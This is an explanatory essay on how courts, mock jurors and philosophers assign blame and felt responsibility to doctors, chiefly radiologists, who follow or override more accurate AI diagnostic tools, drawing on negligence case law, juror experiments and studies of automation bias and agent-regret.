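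Formally reassigning responsibility has limits too. Suppose a hospital announces that radiologists will not have to answer for the output of the 80% tool. A radiologist who knows the tool's record, sees blood on a scan and lets the all-clear through would still be to blame. The hospital would also deserve blame for giving the task to a tool that is worse than its staff. A user-in-charge who saw his car swerve at a cyclist in the morning and switched the feature on again in the afternoon might commit no driving offence if the car then hit someone, but the victim's family would have good reason to blame him.

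A hospital with a 99% tool could have better grounds for sending some of the tool's all-clears to the ward without a radiologist's reading. It might do this for adults who have never had brain surgery, publish the test results behind the decision, and name a manager who answers for the misses. The radiologists would then not be answerable for scans they were never meant to read. They would still be answerable for the others, and for reporting any pattern of misses they noticed.

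Rule-makers have not yet created an equivalent of the user-in-charge for most of medicine. According to epocrates, regulation and liability still assume a supervising human, and payment systems have no category for care without a clinician. Axios reports that the US Food and Drug Administration has begun to discuss assessing medical devices that use generative AI much as doctors are assessed, but that who would be liable for their errors remains largely unsettled. In the meantime, a doctor may have to supervise a tool that would do better without her. She can show her managers the results and ask them to change the arrangement. If she stops checking but keeps signing, the family of a patient whose bleed she would have seen can hold her responsible, because checking was still her job.

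## How courts and mock jurors judge following and overriding

If that family sues, a court has to decide whether the doctor was negligent, meaning that she failed to take reasonable care. The court compares her conduct with what a reasonably competent doctor would have done with the information available at the time, so a doctor can be wrong, and a patient injured, without negligence. In *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* (2026), the Oxford legal scholar Amelie Berz explains how English courts make that comparison and what changes when a machine is more accurate than the doctor.

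### The English tests

The leading case is *Bolam v Friern Hospital Management Committee* (1957). A patient was severely injured during electroconvulsive therapy, in which doctors pass a current through the brain to cause a seizure. His doctors had neither given him a relaxant drug nor held him down. He lost his negligence claim because accepted medical practice varied at the time. Under the *Bolam* test, a doctor is not negligent if she follows a practice that a responsible body of medical opinion accepts as proper.

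On its own, this test would let a profession excuse any practice that enough of its members shared. *Bolitho v City and Hackney Health Authority* (1997) limits it. In that case, a child died after doctors did not put a breathing tube into his airway. The House of Lords, then the highest court, held that the medical opinion supporting a doctor must have a logical basis, so the experts must have weighed the risks against the benefits. It accepted that they had done so, and the claim failed.

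Suppose the radiologist sees what looks like blood but follows the 95% tool's all-clear and sends home a man with a 5% chance of a bleed. Under *Bolam*, she needs expert witnesses to testify that responsible radiologists would do the same. Under *Bolitho*, the court can reject their opinion if they can't explain why she accepted that risk when a colleague could have read the scan. In *Marriott* (1999), a court was prepared to find a decision not to refer a patient indefensible even though serious harm was unlikely.

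Courts weigh how likely the harm was, how bad it would be, how burdensome a precaution would have been and how useful the activity is. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand compressed this into a formula. Failing to take a precaution is negligent if

B < P × L

where B is the cost of the precaution, P the probability of the harm and L its size. Berz points out that the formula is not part of English law but makes explicit a weighing that English judges already do. Suppose a second reading costs €200, including the occasional unnecessary night in hospital, and a missed bleed costs €500,000. If the second radiologist would catch nine in ten of these bleeds, her reading cuts the risk from 5% to 0.5%, which is worth €22,500. With the 99% tool it is still worth €4,500. On these figures, the first radiologist could justify preferring the tool's reading to her own and still be negligent for sending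 the man home without asking anyone else.

Courts deciding negligence hold every doctor to the same minimum standard, even one who is inexperienced or easily flustered, though such traits may affect how much blame the doctor deserves. They do count relevant knowledge that other doctors lack, so a radiologist who has noticed a pattern in the tool's misses has to act on it. Exhaustion after a double shift might reduce her blame, but it would probably be a poor defence to negligence. A finding of negligence is therefore better evidence that she had no justification than that she had no excuse.

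Judges also rely on clinical guidelines, such as those of England's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE). Following a guideline is ordinarily strong evidence that a doctor acted reasonably, unless the guideline is demonstrably flawed. A doctor who departed from one has to explain why, or the court may infer that she was negligent.

A tool's output for one patient does not have the standing of a guideline, because no panel has examined it. If NICE recommends the tool, that helps a radiologist show that relying on it is generally reasonable, but she would still have to explain why she relied on it for a patient whose notes gave her a reason not to.

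### Whether a better tool creates a duty to follow it

In 2019 Michael Froomkin, Ian Kerr and Joelle Pineau predicted that malpractice law would come to require doctors to use machines in some areas of diagnosis once the machines were demonstrably better than people. But in their article, *When AIs Outperform Doctors*, they also warned of "tort-induced over-reliance", meaning that the threat of lawsuits could push doctors to rely on machines too much.

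Berz quotes their prediction and argues that statistical superiority alone creates no duty to use a tool or follow it. One reason is that a tool's published accuracy may not hold for the doctor's own patients. Regulatory approval doesn't settle this, because in her view current standards for AI give doctors much less assurance than drug approval does. She also argues that a tool that outperforms the average doctor may not outperform a particular doctor, so a patient who sues would have to show that the tool's superiority was decisive for that doctor and that patient. Finally, a duty based on averages could sacrifice the minority of patients for whom a tool does worse.

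She proposes that a duty can arise only if the tool has regulatory approval, a body such as NICE has endorsed it, and doctors have enough information about it. In her view, doctors need to know before deployment what the tool is for, where its data came from and how well it performs. Once it is in use, they also need to understand in clinical terms why it produced each output. For example, the tool might mark the region of an image that most influenced the result, or it might list the facts about the patient that raised a risk score and include a warning if the patient is unlike the people in the training data.

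If these conditions hold, a doctor who departs from the tool has to give a reason beyond unease, such as evidence that the tool is biased or that the patient falls outside its scope. Following such a tool is normally reasonable, but a doctor may be negligent if she uses it outside its scope or ignores a marked region that makes no sense for the suspected diagnosis. She may also have to investigate further when the consequences are grave and she can't tell why the tool gave its output.

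The objections about averages are strong when a hospital knows only the tool's overall accuracy, but weaker when it has a record of past disagreements between clinicians and the tool over similar patients. Berz says that the law is concerned with the particular and not the average, but nobody can estimate the risk to a particular patient without looking at what happened to others like him. *Bolitho* requires experts to weigh risks, and they need figures on similar patients to do so.

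Her condition that doctors can interpret each output is harder to defend. Suppose the 99% tool flags a bleed without giving a reason, and the radiologist sees no bleed. On the earlier figures, the patient has a 55% chance of having one. If she sends him home because the tool gave no explanation, she puts him at serious risk to avoid a cheap second reading. Berz would say that she had no duty to follow the tool but had to use her discretion reasonably, and a court could easily find that she didn't.

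The prediction and Berz's reply may differ less than they seem to. Berz accepts that if relying on a tool becomes ordinary practice, *Bolam* will apply to it as to any other practice, and doctors will have to justify departing from it. She disagrees with Froomkin, Kerr and Pineau mainly about whether proof of a tool's superiority is enough to create a duty, or whether professional bodies must first endorse the tool or doctors adopt it. The prediction may not yet apply to a radiologist reading head scans, because the pooled evidence shows that such tools perform only as well as experienced clinicians.

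Missing records can also affect the result. In *Keefe v The Isle of Man Steam Packet Co* (2010), an employer had failed to carry out mandatory noise assessments, and the court viewed the employer's evidence sceptically and the worker's more favourably. In *Shawe-Lincoln v Neelakandan* (2012), the court declined to hold a missing call log against the defendant because nobody had a duty to keep it. Berz thinks judges could apply the same reasoning to a hospital that deleted a tool's outputs when it should have kept them. A radiologist's note of why she accepted or rejected the tool's message could also matter, since without it the court has to guess how she weighed the message against the other evidence.

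### Why simulations have to fill the gap

There are few real judgments to test this against. In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (September 2026), Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues say they simulated a lawsuit partly because there were too few real negligence cases involving medical AI. The High Court's 2025 ruling in *Ayinde* concerned lawyers who had not looked up citations, so it gives little guidance on a professional who disagrees with a reliable tool about a difficult case.

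Such a delay is normal with new technology. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* cites data from Cook County, Illinois, where the first lawsuit came more than ten years after ultrasound was introduced, eight years after CT and four years after MRI. Most malpractice cases also settle out of court and out of the public record, and the rest can take years, according to Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*.

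In the United States, juries often decide whether a doctor acted reasonably, after hearing experts for both sides. Researchers can therefore study these judgments by giving ordinary people an invented lawsuit, changing one detail at a time and comparing the answers. These experiments don't test the English rules, and participants don't hear rival experts or deliberate. Their opinions still matter to real cases because lawyers negotiating a settlement have to guess what a jury would do.

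### The chemotherapy experiments

One prediction was that doctors would be legally safest giving standard care whatever the AI advised. AuntMinnie's *4 steps for physicians to influence AI legal issues* reports a legal argument that, under current law, the safest way to use medical AI is to confirm decisions a doctor would make anyway. That would discourage doctors from following the tool in cases where it could improve on their own judgement.

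Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) tested the prediction in March 2020, in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* They recruited a nationally representative sample of about 2,000 US adults and analysed 1,356 of them, having excluded mainly people who failed comprehension checks. Each participant read one of four versions of a story about a woman with ovarian cancer. An approved system, Oncology-AI, recommended either the standard dose of a chemotherapy drug, 900 mg every three weeks, or a nonstandard dose of 4,500 mg. The doctor accepted or rejected the advice, and the treatment harmed the patient. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, whether a reasonable doctor could have made the same decision.

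Tacconelli and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2023 with 1,202 US adults and 1,358 German adults. They also asked 248 German physicians, because German courts rely heavily on medical experts they appoint. The table gives the average ratings, with higher ratings meaning less risk of liability.

| Dose given | AI's advice | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German adults | German physicians |
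|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Accepted | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Standard | Rejected | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| Nonstandard | Accepted | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Nonstandard | Rejected | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

In 2020, mock jurors rated a doctor who accepted the AI's advice 1.22 points higher than one who gave the same dose against its advice, whichever dose it was. Giving the standard dose added only 0.68 points. They therefore rated a doctor who gave five times the standard dose on the AI's recommendation higher than one who rejected that recommendation and gave the standard dose. This contradicts the prediction that standard care would always be the safer choice.

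US adults in 2023 gave ratings in the same order, but accepting the advice added 0.42 points, about a third as much as before. Tacconelli and colleagues found no meaningful difference between accepting and rejecting the nonstandard advice. They had worded the question slightly differently, so the smaller effect may not reflect a change in public opinion. German adults gave more weight to standard care. The physicians, all from academic hospitals, rated both kinds of acceptance about equally, though only about 60 rated each version.

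These ratings don't show why participants favoured doctors who accepted the advice. The AI had regulatory approval and the hospital used it routinely, so they may have thought the doctor had good evidence for the dose. They may equally have thought a doctor should do what the system recommends. They also knew about the harm, so they could infer that the advice was wrong when the doctor accepted it and right when he rejected it.

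### The missed-bleed experiments

Michael Bernstein, a radiology researcher at Brown University, and his colleagues have run experiments that closely resemble the running example. In the one they published in 2025, more than 1,300 people acted as jurors in invented lawsuits against radiologists. One radiologist had missed a brain bleed and another an abnormality in a patient's chest. The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of five conditions. One condition had no AI. In the other four, the AI had either missed the abnormality too or found it, and some participants learned its error rates.

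Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) reports the results for the bleed case. The table shows three of them next to the chance that the radiologist was sending home a patient with a bleed. That chance comes from the example of the 1,000 scans with the 95% tool.

| AI's result | Participants who sided with the patient | Chance of a bleed in the example |
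|---|---|---|
| No AI | Just over 56% | 1.2% |
| No bleed | 50% | Under 0.1% |
| Bleed | Nearly 75% | 19% |

The radiologist without a tool misses 10 bleeds and correctly clears 810 scans, so 1.2% of the scans she clears contain a bleed. When she and the tool both report no bleed, they miss 0.5 bleeds among 770 scans.

In this experiment, the gap between following and overriding came mostly from overriding. Compared with using no AI tool, contradicting a correct AI raised the share of participants siding with the patient by almost 20 percentage points, while agreeing with a mistaken AI lowered it by only about six. If the five groups were roughly equal in size, each had at most about 270 people, so chance alone could produce a six-point difference.

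However, the radiologist whom the AI agreed with had found no bleed herself, so she had not deferred to it. The experiment did not include a radiologist who saw a bleed but trusted the tool and reported a clear scan, so it does not show how jurors would judge a professional who sets aside her own reading for a better one.

The percentages themselves are a poor guide to deserved blame. More than half the participants sided with the patient even without an AI, although a radiologist who takes ordinary care will sometimes miss a bleed. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* quotes Leonard Berlin, who studied malpractice suits, on why jurors find such misses hard to excuse. Even a layperson can see an abnormality once someone has pointed it out, so jurors wonder how a trained specialist missed it. A correct alarm from the AI may make the miss even harder to excuse, since the patient's lawyer can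 show that software pointed out the bleed before the patient went home. The differences between conditions are more informative, because the patient suffered the same harm in each.

Learning the AI's error rates made participants more lenient towards radiologists, whether the radiologists had agreed with the AI or contradicted it. When both had missed the bleed, the share siding with the patient fell from a half to a third if participants knew the AI's false omission rate, the proportion of its all-clears that are wrong. Bernstein suggests that people tend to think of AI as "magic" and sympathise more with those who disagree with it once they know it makes mistakes.

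In a later experiment, published in *Nature Health* in March 2026, Bernstein's group kept the disagreement between radiologist and AI but varied how the radiologist worked. In the preprint, *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, 282 participants read about a 50-year-old man in an emergency department. The AI correctly flagged his scan as abnormal, but the radiologist reported no bleed. He received a clot-dissolving drug and suffered irreversible brain damage. In one version, the radiologist read the scan once, after seeing the AI's result. In the other, she read it once without the AI and again after seeing its result.

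Of the 142 participants told about one reading, 106 (74.7%) sided with the patient, compared with 74 of the 140 (52.9%) told about two. If the number of readings had no effect, a difference at least that large would occur in about 2 of 10,000 such experiments. With two readings, the radiologist who overrode a correct alarm did about as well as the radiologist without AI in the earlier experiment, though comparing across experiments is less reliable than comparing within one.

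### Care or conformity

Jurors who judge care would consider how thoroughly the radiologist worked and how strong the warning was, while jurors who judge conformity would consider only whether she did what the software recommended. Both would be harder on the radiologist who contradicted the AI, because she departed from the tool and also took the largest risk. The missed-bleed results in the table therefore can't show which standard jurors used. The chemotherapy experiments can't either, because they don't describe how carefully the doctor reached his decision.

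The comparison of one reading with two is the best evidence that jurors care about more than whether a radiologist agreed with the machine. Both radiologists rejected the same correct alarm, so jurors who cared only about agreement would have judged them alike. AuntMinnie's *Can AI reduce malpractice risk for radiologists?* suggests that jurors may reward the deliberate process of reading twice and see a single reading as passive deference to the machine. The first explanation is plausible, but the second can't be right for this experiment, because the radiologist who read the scan once also overruled the machine. Participants may have thought instead that she dismissed the alarm too quickly.

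But one radiologist both looked twice and formed an opinion before the AI could influence it. A version in which she looked twice after seeing the AI's result would separate the two effects. Penn State reports that the study did not explore why participants answered as they did. A second look by the same radiologist also protects less than a juror may think, because whatever misled her the first time is likely to mislead her again. A hospital could introduce double reading mainly to impress juries and gain little accuracy from it.

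Disclosing error rates is also a useful test, because it changes what jurors know about the strength of the AI's warning without changing what the radiologist did. But disclosure made mock jurors more lenient both when she had agreed with the AI and when she had contradicted it. They may have used the figures as evidence, or they may simply have remembered that everyone makes mistakes. To find out, researchers could tell one group that few of the AI's alarms are false and another that most are. If jurors treat the figures as evidence, the first group should blame a radiologist who dismissed an alarm much more than the second group does.

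Even jurors who want to use such figures could misinterpret them. A juror told that 32% of the 95% tool's alarms are false might conclude that a radiologist who dismissed one ignored a 68% chance of a bleed, although her own reading had lowered that chance to 19%. A fair trial would need an expert to explain the difference, and would need the hospital's record of past disagreements to support the explanation.

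Fear of juries can change what professionals do. Grayson Baird, who worked on both missed-bleed experiments, says in the Penn State account that radiologists have an incentive not to disagree with AI, because a mistaken disagreement "will be used against you", and that patients then bear the anxiety and cost of extra tests. Accepting every disputed alarm is probably worthwhile with the 95% tool, but with the 80% tool it finds only 8 more bleeds in 1,000 scans while adding 162 false alarms. Jurors who penalised every wrong override equally would encourage radiologists to accept disputed alarms from either tool.

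No variation so far tests whether following an AI protects a careless professional. According to AJMC (2026), it is unknown whether reading twice would reduce liability when the AI also misses the abnormality. Researchers could compare how jurors judge two radiologists who agreed with a mistaken all-clear, one who read the scan carefully first and one who barely looked. Jurors who base blame on care would be much harder on the careless one. If jurors excused both equally, their leniency towards professionals who follow an AI would not be evidence that those professionals deserve less blame.

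## Whether the feeling should match the blame

A radiologist who wrongly sent a patient home may feel guilty, whatever a court decides, or she may feel less responsible because she followed the software. Either reaction can be justified in two ways: it can fit the facts, or it can do some good whether or not it fits. For example, fear fits the situation of a climber on a narrow ledge because he is in danger, but he may be safer if he stays calm. So if the radiologist feels less responsible, we can ask whether she really is, and whether patients are better off if she feels that way.

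### The lorry driver

"Feeling responsible" can refer to several feelings. One is a professional's sense that she must explain what she did, which is justified whether she followed the algorithm or overrode it. Another is guilt, the sense that she did something wrong, which is justified only if she decided badly. The standard for deciding badly is the same in both cases.

A third feeling fits people who did nothing wrong. The philosopher Bernard Williams described it using a lorry driver who runs over a child. In Sussman's retelling in *Is Agent-Regret Rational?* (2014), the driver is sober, attentive and driving at a safe speed when the child darts out. We would still expect the driver to feel something like self-reproach. Williams called this agent-regret, which is distress about the bad consequences of one's own act when one is not morally responsible for them. Bystanders can also wish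 the accident had not happened, but only the driver can regret having killed the child.

Williams didn't think the driver was confused. We feel sorry for him and tell him it was not his fault. But in a passage that the legal scholar Voyiakis quotes, Williams says that our sympathy presupposes "something special about his relation to the happening", which his lack of fault does not remove. We would be uneasy about a driver who agreed at once that it was not his fault and went on to his next delivery.

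Sussman asks whether the feeling is rational. The question is difficult because the driver, in reproaching himself, seems to accuse himself of something he did not do. His feeling is accurate if it is a sense that he killed a child, but false if it is a sense that he drove badly. He may find the two hard to separate, since he is likely to go over the last few seconds again and again, looking for a mistake.

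The radiologist who followed a wrong all-clear on good grounds is in a similar position. She caused the harm less directly than the driver did, because it also depended on the bleed, the software and the discharge. But her report led to that discharge, and she had seen the blood. Without the tool she would have reported it, which may make her regret worse than the driver's. The radiologist who overrode a correct alarm on good grounds similarly thinks that the right answer was on her screen and she dismissed it. Agent-regret fits both radiologists, and I see no reason why it should be stronger in the one who overrode the tool.

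The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Dale Miller argued in 1986 that people react more strongly to a bad outcome when it follows unusual behaviour. For example, someone who has an accident on the way home will usually regret it more if he took an unfamiliar route that day. In a department where nearly everyone accepts the tool's messages, overriding one is unusual, so a radiologist could feel worse about a bad outcome after an override, even if she had excellent grounds for it. Her extra distress would not be evidence of how well she had decided.

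Her colleagues' reactions matter too. In *Agent-regret, accidents, and respect*, Wojtowicz looks for ways to respond, without blame, to people who cause harm through no fault of their own. He starts from the fact that people understand themselves partly through the particular things they have done. He thinks some guidance may come from tort law and from restorative justice, in which the person who caused a harm and the person who suffered it try to repair it together. A colleague who tells the radiologist "it was the software" means well but denies something she knows she did. It would be kinder to say "you made a good decision and it went terribly wrong", because she can believe that.

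### Twenty careless radiologists

Williams's driver did nothing wrong, but in *The Moral of Moral Luck*, the philosopher Susan Wolf considers a driver whose slight negligence contributes to a child's death. He had not had his brakes inspected as recently as he should have. Other drivers neglected their brakes just as much, but no child ran in front of them. If he has more to feel guilty about than they do, luck has made a moral difference. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Luck*, many people think luck should never make a moral difference, but preventing it from doing so may be impossible.

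Suppose 20 radiologists each think they see blood on a scan, get an all-clear from the 95% tool, and accept it without a thought because they want to go home. On the earlier figures, each patient has a 5% chance of a bleed, so on average one of the 20 patients has one. If guilt fits only when harm follows, the other 19 radiologists have nothing to feel guilty about, although they were just as careless. It makes more sense for all 20 to feel the same guilt, and for the unlucky one to feel agent-regret about her patient as well.

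| What the radiologist did | What happened | Guilt | Agent-regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed on good grounds | Patient harmed | Does not fit | Fits |
| Overrode on good grounds | Patient harmed | Does not fit | Fits |
| Followed in order to go home | Patient harmed | Fits | Fits |
| Followed in order to go home | Patient unharmed | Fits equally | Does not fit |

A believer in moral luck would object to the last row because they think guilt should be greater when the patient is harmed. The table at least explains why the unlucky radiologist should feel much worse than the other 19 even though she is no worse a doctor. It also shows that feelings are most likely to be wrong among the 19, who will probably never hear about their patients again and so have nothing to prompt the guilt they ought to feel.

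### Taking on responsibility without being to blame

In *Responsibility Gaps and Black Box Healthcare AI*, Lang, Nyholm and Blumenthal-Barby (2023) think a doctor in this position should do more than feel regret. In their example, a radiologist suspects a tumour is malignant, but a system with a better record than his classifies it as benign with high confidence. He has disagreed with the system before and been wrong, so he defers and does not recommend a biopsy. The tumour is malignant, and the patient dies.

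They argue that an opaque system leaves four jobs that nobody can fully do: predicting which patients it will get wrong, explaining its output to a patient, accounting for the harm afterwards, and preventing the same error from happening again. Nobody can have a duty to do the impossible, so part of the responsibility belongs to no one. They want clinicians and hospitals to voluntarily take responsibility for explaining the output and accounting for the harm, and developers to do the same for predicting and correcting errors. The radiologist would tell the patient that he had relied on technology that is rarely wrong, that this had caused grave harm, and that he was sorry to have failed in his responsibility. The hospital might help with the costs even if it did not regard the error as malpractice.

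Going beyond one's duty in this way is usually optional. Lang and colleagues borrow from the philosopher Shlomo Cohen the idea of "forced supererogation", a situation in which the only options are heroism and doing wrong. Taking on the responsibility is then especially praiseworthy, while refusing is wrong but not blameworthy. They think refusing is wrong because everyone involved chose to use the system knowing that it would sometimes fail for reasons nobody could explain. They also fear that doctors who insist they are blameless will become complacent and accept the system's advice without scrutiny.

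They consider the objection that this is unfair to the radiologist, who ought to defer to the better system and then has to bear the burden of having done so. They answer that some situations are harsh, and that sharing the burden makes it lighter. Sharing does help, but they concede the objection by calling the situation harsh.

Another worry is that a family will treat an apology as an admission and sue. Lang and colleagues reply that a more accurate system should leave fewer errors to sue over. Whether this leads to fewer lawsuits depends on how much an apology encourages families to sue. The 95% tool halves the number of bleeds the radiologist misses. If apologising more than doubled the chance that a family sued, she would face more claims with the tool than without it.

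Lang and colleagues also reject the suggestion that sympathy is enough, because it leaves the gap in responsibility unfilled. But the gap is probably smaller than they think. A hospital can find out that a tool does badly on patients who have had brain surgery, even if it doesn't know why, and a developer can retrain the tool and test it again, as Lang and colleagues themselves ask developers to do. Explaining the decision to the family is also a duty, since the radiologist is answerable for it in any case.

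The apology is the weakest part of the proposal. The radiologist can take on duties by promising to meet the family again and to report the error, but saying that she failed doesn't make it true. If she decided well, the apology Lang and colleagues suggest is inaccurate, and it might lead the family to demand her dismissal when the tool is what needs attention. She could instead express fitting regret without unwarranted guilt by saying that she saw something that worried her, that she trusted the software because it had been right more often than she was, and that she is deeply sorry it was wrong about him.

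### Whether feeling responsible makes people check

A feeling of responsibility that does not match the blame might still be worth having if it made professionals more careful. Relying on an automated aid can make people less careful. In *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, 80 students did a simplified flying task in which they steered while watching gauges and a map. Half of them had an aid that announced events and told them what to do. The aid failed to announce 6 of the 100 events, and students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six, compared with 0.18 for students without it. On six other events the aid gave a wrong instruction, and students followed it an average of 3.92 times, although they knew that the gauges were always right.

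The students with the aid still did better overall, responding correctly to about 89 events compared with 84 for the others. A feeling that made them ignore the aid would therefore have led to more errors than their over-reliance did. They needed to glance at the gauge before obeying the aid, because the gauge would have shown whether the aid was right.

Researchers have tried to encourage such checks by making people accountable, with mixed results. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had pilots fly scenarios with automated systems and found that imposing accountability made no significant difference to their performance. But pilots who said they felt accountable for their performance and for how they used the automation checked it against other instruments more often and made fewer errors. That finding comes from an analysis after the experiment, so it may only show that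 careful pilots both check and feel accountable.

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick's 2000 experiment gave clearer support. People held accountable for their overall performance, or for the accuracy of their decisions, were less prone to over-rely on the automation. A hospital that wants radiologists to check should probably hold them to account for accuracy rather than for how many scans they read in an hour. There is little later work to rely on. Wilkins, in a thesis on the subject, cites the 2000 experiment as evidence that accountability can improve performance, but found surprisingly little research on accountability in work with machines and was unsure whether older findings would carry over. Cummings, in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*, warns that accountability could erode if a system's design weakens its users' sense of moral agency. This is a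 plausible but unmeasured worry, mainly about military systems.

These experiments concern people who expect to have to explain themselves. They suggest that feeling answerable is useful, but they do not show that guilt after a reasonable decision makes anyone more careful. Feeling answerable is appropriate whether or not the radiologist follows the tool.

### When the feeling is too heavy

Strong guilt can also lead professionals to draw the wrong lesson from a bad outcome. Suppose a radiologist who always follows the 95% tool loses a patient who would have been better off if she had trusted her own reading. If she then trusts only her own readings out of guilt, she will miss twice as many bleeds and raise twice as many false alarms as before.

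She might instead become defensive and report a bleed whenever either she or the tool finds one. She would miss almost no bleeds but raise nearly three times as many false alarms as the tool, which on the earlier figures is worthwhile only if a miss is more than 19 times as bad as a false alarm. A miss may be that much worse, but this should be judged by what happens to patients. A radiologist who remembers one man's family will find it hard to keep her dread of another such meeting from affecting that judgment, much as fear of jurors can push her towards accepting every alarm.

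The burden also adds up. A radiologist who sees 40 bleeds a year and follows the 95% tool will miss about 60 over a 30-year career. If she felt she had done wrong each time, she would be mistaken, and the feeling might drive a good doctor out of the profession. Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, warn that people who take on too much responsibility for errors made with AI risk burnout and moral injury, which is lasting distress at having violated one's own conscience, though they measured neither.

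### What people say they feel

Three recent sets of experiments suggest that how responsible professionals feel when they follow a tool depends heavily on the situation. The discussion so far has assumed that they feel less responsible.

In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) asked 274 people to supervise a simulated delivery drone. The drone got into trouble ten times, and each time the supervisor had a few seconds to choose what to do. Everyone saw six actions, but a support system let some participants choose from all six and others from only four, two or one. The researchers had designed the system never to rule out the correct action. In the last round, every action led to a crash, so that everyone experienced a failure. Participants then rated their responsibility on a seven-point scale.

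Participants with one available action felt less responsible than all the others. Those with two felt about as responsible as those with four or six. The restrictions improved accuracy only when they left a single action. The researchers state in the abstract that ratings of the AI's responsibility did not change, but in the results they report a significant difference between the groups with one and six actions. That part of the study is therefore best left aside.

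The low ratings fit quite well, since people who could only approve one action or do nothing had little control. The higher ratings are more puzzling, because no available action could have prevented the final crash. People who chose among six actions had no more power to stop it than people who had one, but they didn't know this and presumably thought a better choice would have saved the drone. A radiologist who can reject the tool's message resembles the people with two actions more than the people with one, so the experiment gives little reason to expect her sense of responsibility to fall. It might fall if the hospital made rejecting the message so slow or awkward that she could hardly ever do it.

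Nyilasy and colleagues, by contrast, found that people took more responsibility for a team's mistake when their teammate was an AI system than when it was a human. In four studies with 1,801 participants in total, people read about a two-member team at a bank that had made a mistake with loans, such as discriminating against applicants. The second member was either an AI system or a human colleague, and participants were not told which member had erred. They divided responsibility on a scale from 0 to 100. In all three studies that asked participants to imagine themselves in the team, they gave themselves more responsibility when working with the AI: 48 against 41, 59 against 48, and 56 against 45. They also gave other people more responsibility when those people worked with an AI. In the study that tested an explanation, part of the effect came from participants seeing the AI as less free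 to decide for itself.

These results don't show that working with AI makes people feel more responsible than working alone, because no participant imagined working alone. A scale that divides 100 points between two parties also can't show how strongly anyone feels. Someone could give herself 60 points and feel almost nothing, or 40 and feel terrible. Nyilasy and colleagues think an even split was the rational answer, since neither party was more at fault. That is reasonable if the question is who caused the mistake, but if it is who must answer for it, the AI should get nothing and the bank, which is not on the scale, should get a large share. The participants were also imagining a job that most of them had presumably never done, and the researchers did not register their plans in advance.

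*Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (Leib, Köbis and Soraperra, 2025) comes closest to comparing following advice with overriding it, though the study measured how responsible decision-makers seemed to others, not how responsible they felt. Decision-makers could take 100 points for themselves, or take 60 and give 40 to a charity. Some first received advice from a person or the AI model GPT-4 recommending one of the options. A representative sample of 633 Americans then judged their choices.

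The judges gave decision-makers 62 to 65% of the responsibility when they had followed advice and 82 to 84% when they had gone against it, with the adviser getting the rest. This held for both generous and selfish choices. People who followed an AI were given about two points more responsibility than people who followed a human, but among those who went against the advice, it made no difference whether it came from an AI or a human. The 20-point gap is large, but the judges again had to divide a fixed total, and Leib and colleagues treat this measure as exploratory.

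The judges could also spend up to 20 of their own points to punish decision-makers. They spent 4.3 points on people who followed advice to be selfish, 5.4 on those who were selfish without any advice, and 6.1 on those who were selfish against advice to be generous. That order is defensible, since the last group had ignored a good reason to be generous. But judges also spent slightly more on generous people who had rejected a human's selfish advice (2.2 points) than on those who had received no advice (1.9). Nobody deserves extra punishment for rejecting bad advice and giving to charity. The difference is small, but it suggests that some people punish others simply for departing from advice.

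Leib and colleagues also mention their earlier experiment, in which people felt they shared responsibility with an AI adviser as much as with a human one. Together, these studies do not establish that people generally feel less responsible when they follow a tool. Feelings of responsibility fell most clearly when people had no real choice. People paired with an AI felt more responsible than people paired with a colleague, and the gap between following and defying advice appeared in observers' judgments. None of the experiments tested professionals who had followed or overridden a reliable tool in their own work and then learned that a patient had been harmed.

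To test this directly, researchers could have radiologists read scans with a tool, tell them later which bleeds they had missed, and compare those who followed the tool with those who overrode it and with colleagues who had no tool. They would also have to ask the radiologists separately whether they felt they owed the patient an explanation, whether they thought they had done wrong, and how much they regretted what happened. A single rating of "responsibility" could be equally low for a radiologist who doesn't care about the patient and one who grieves for him but knows she decided well.
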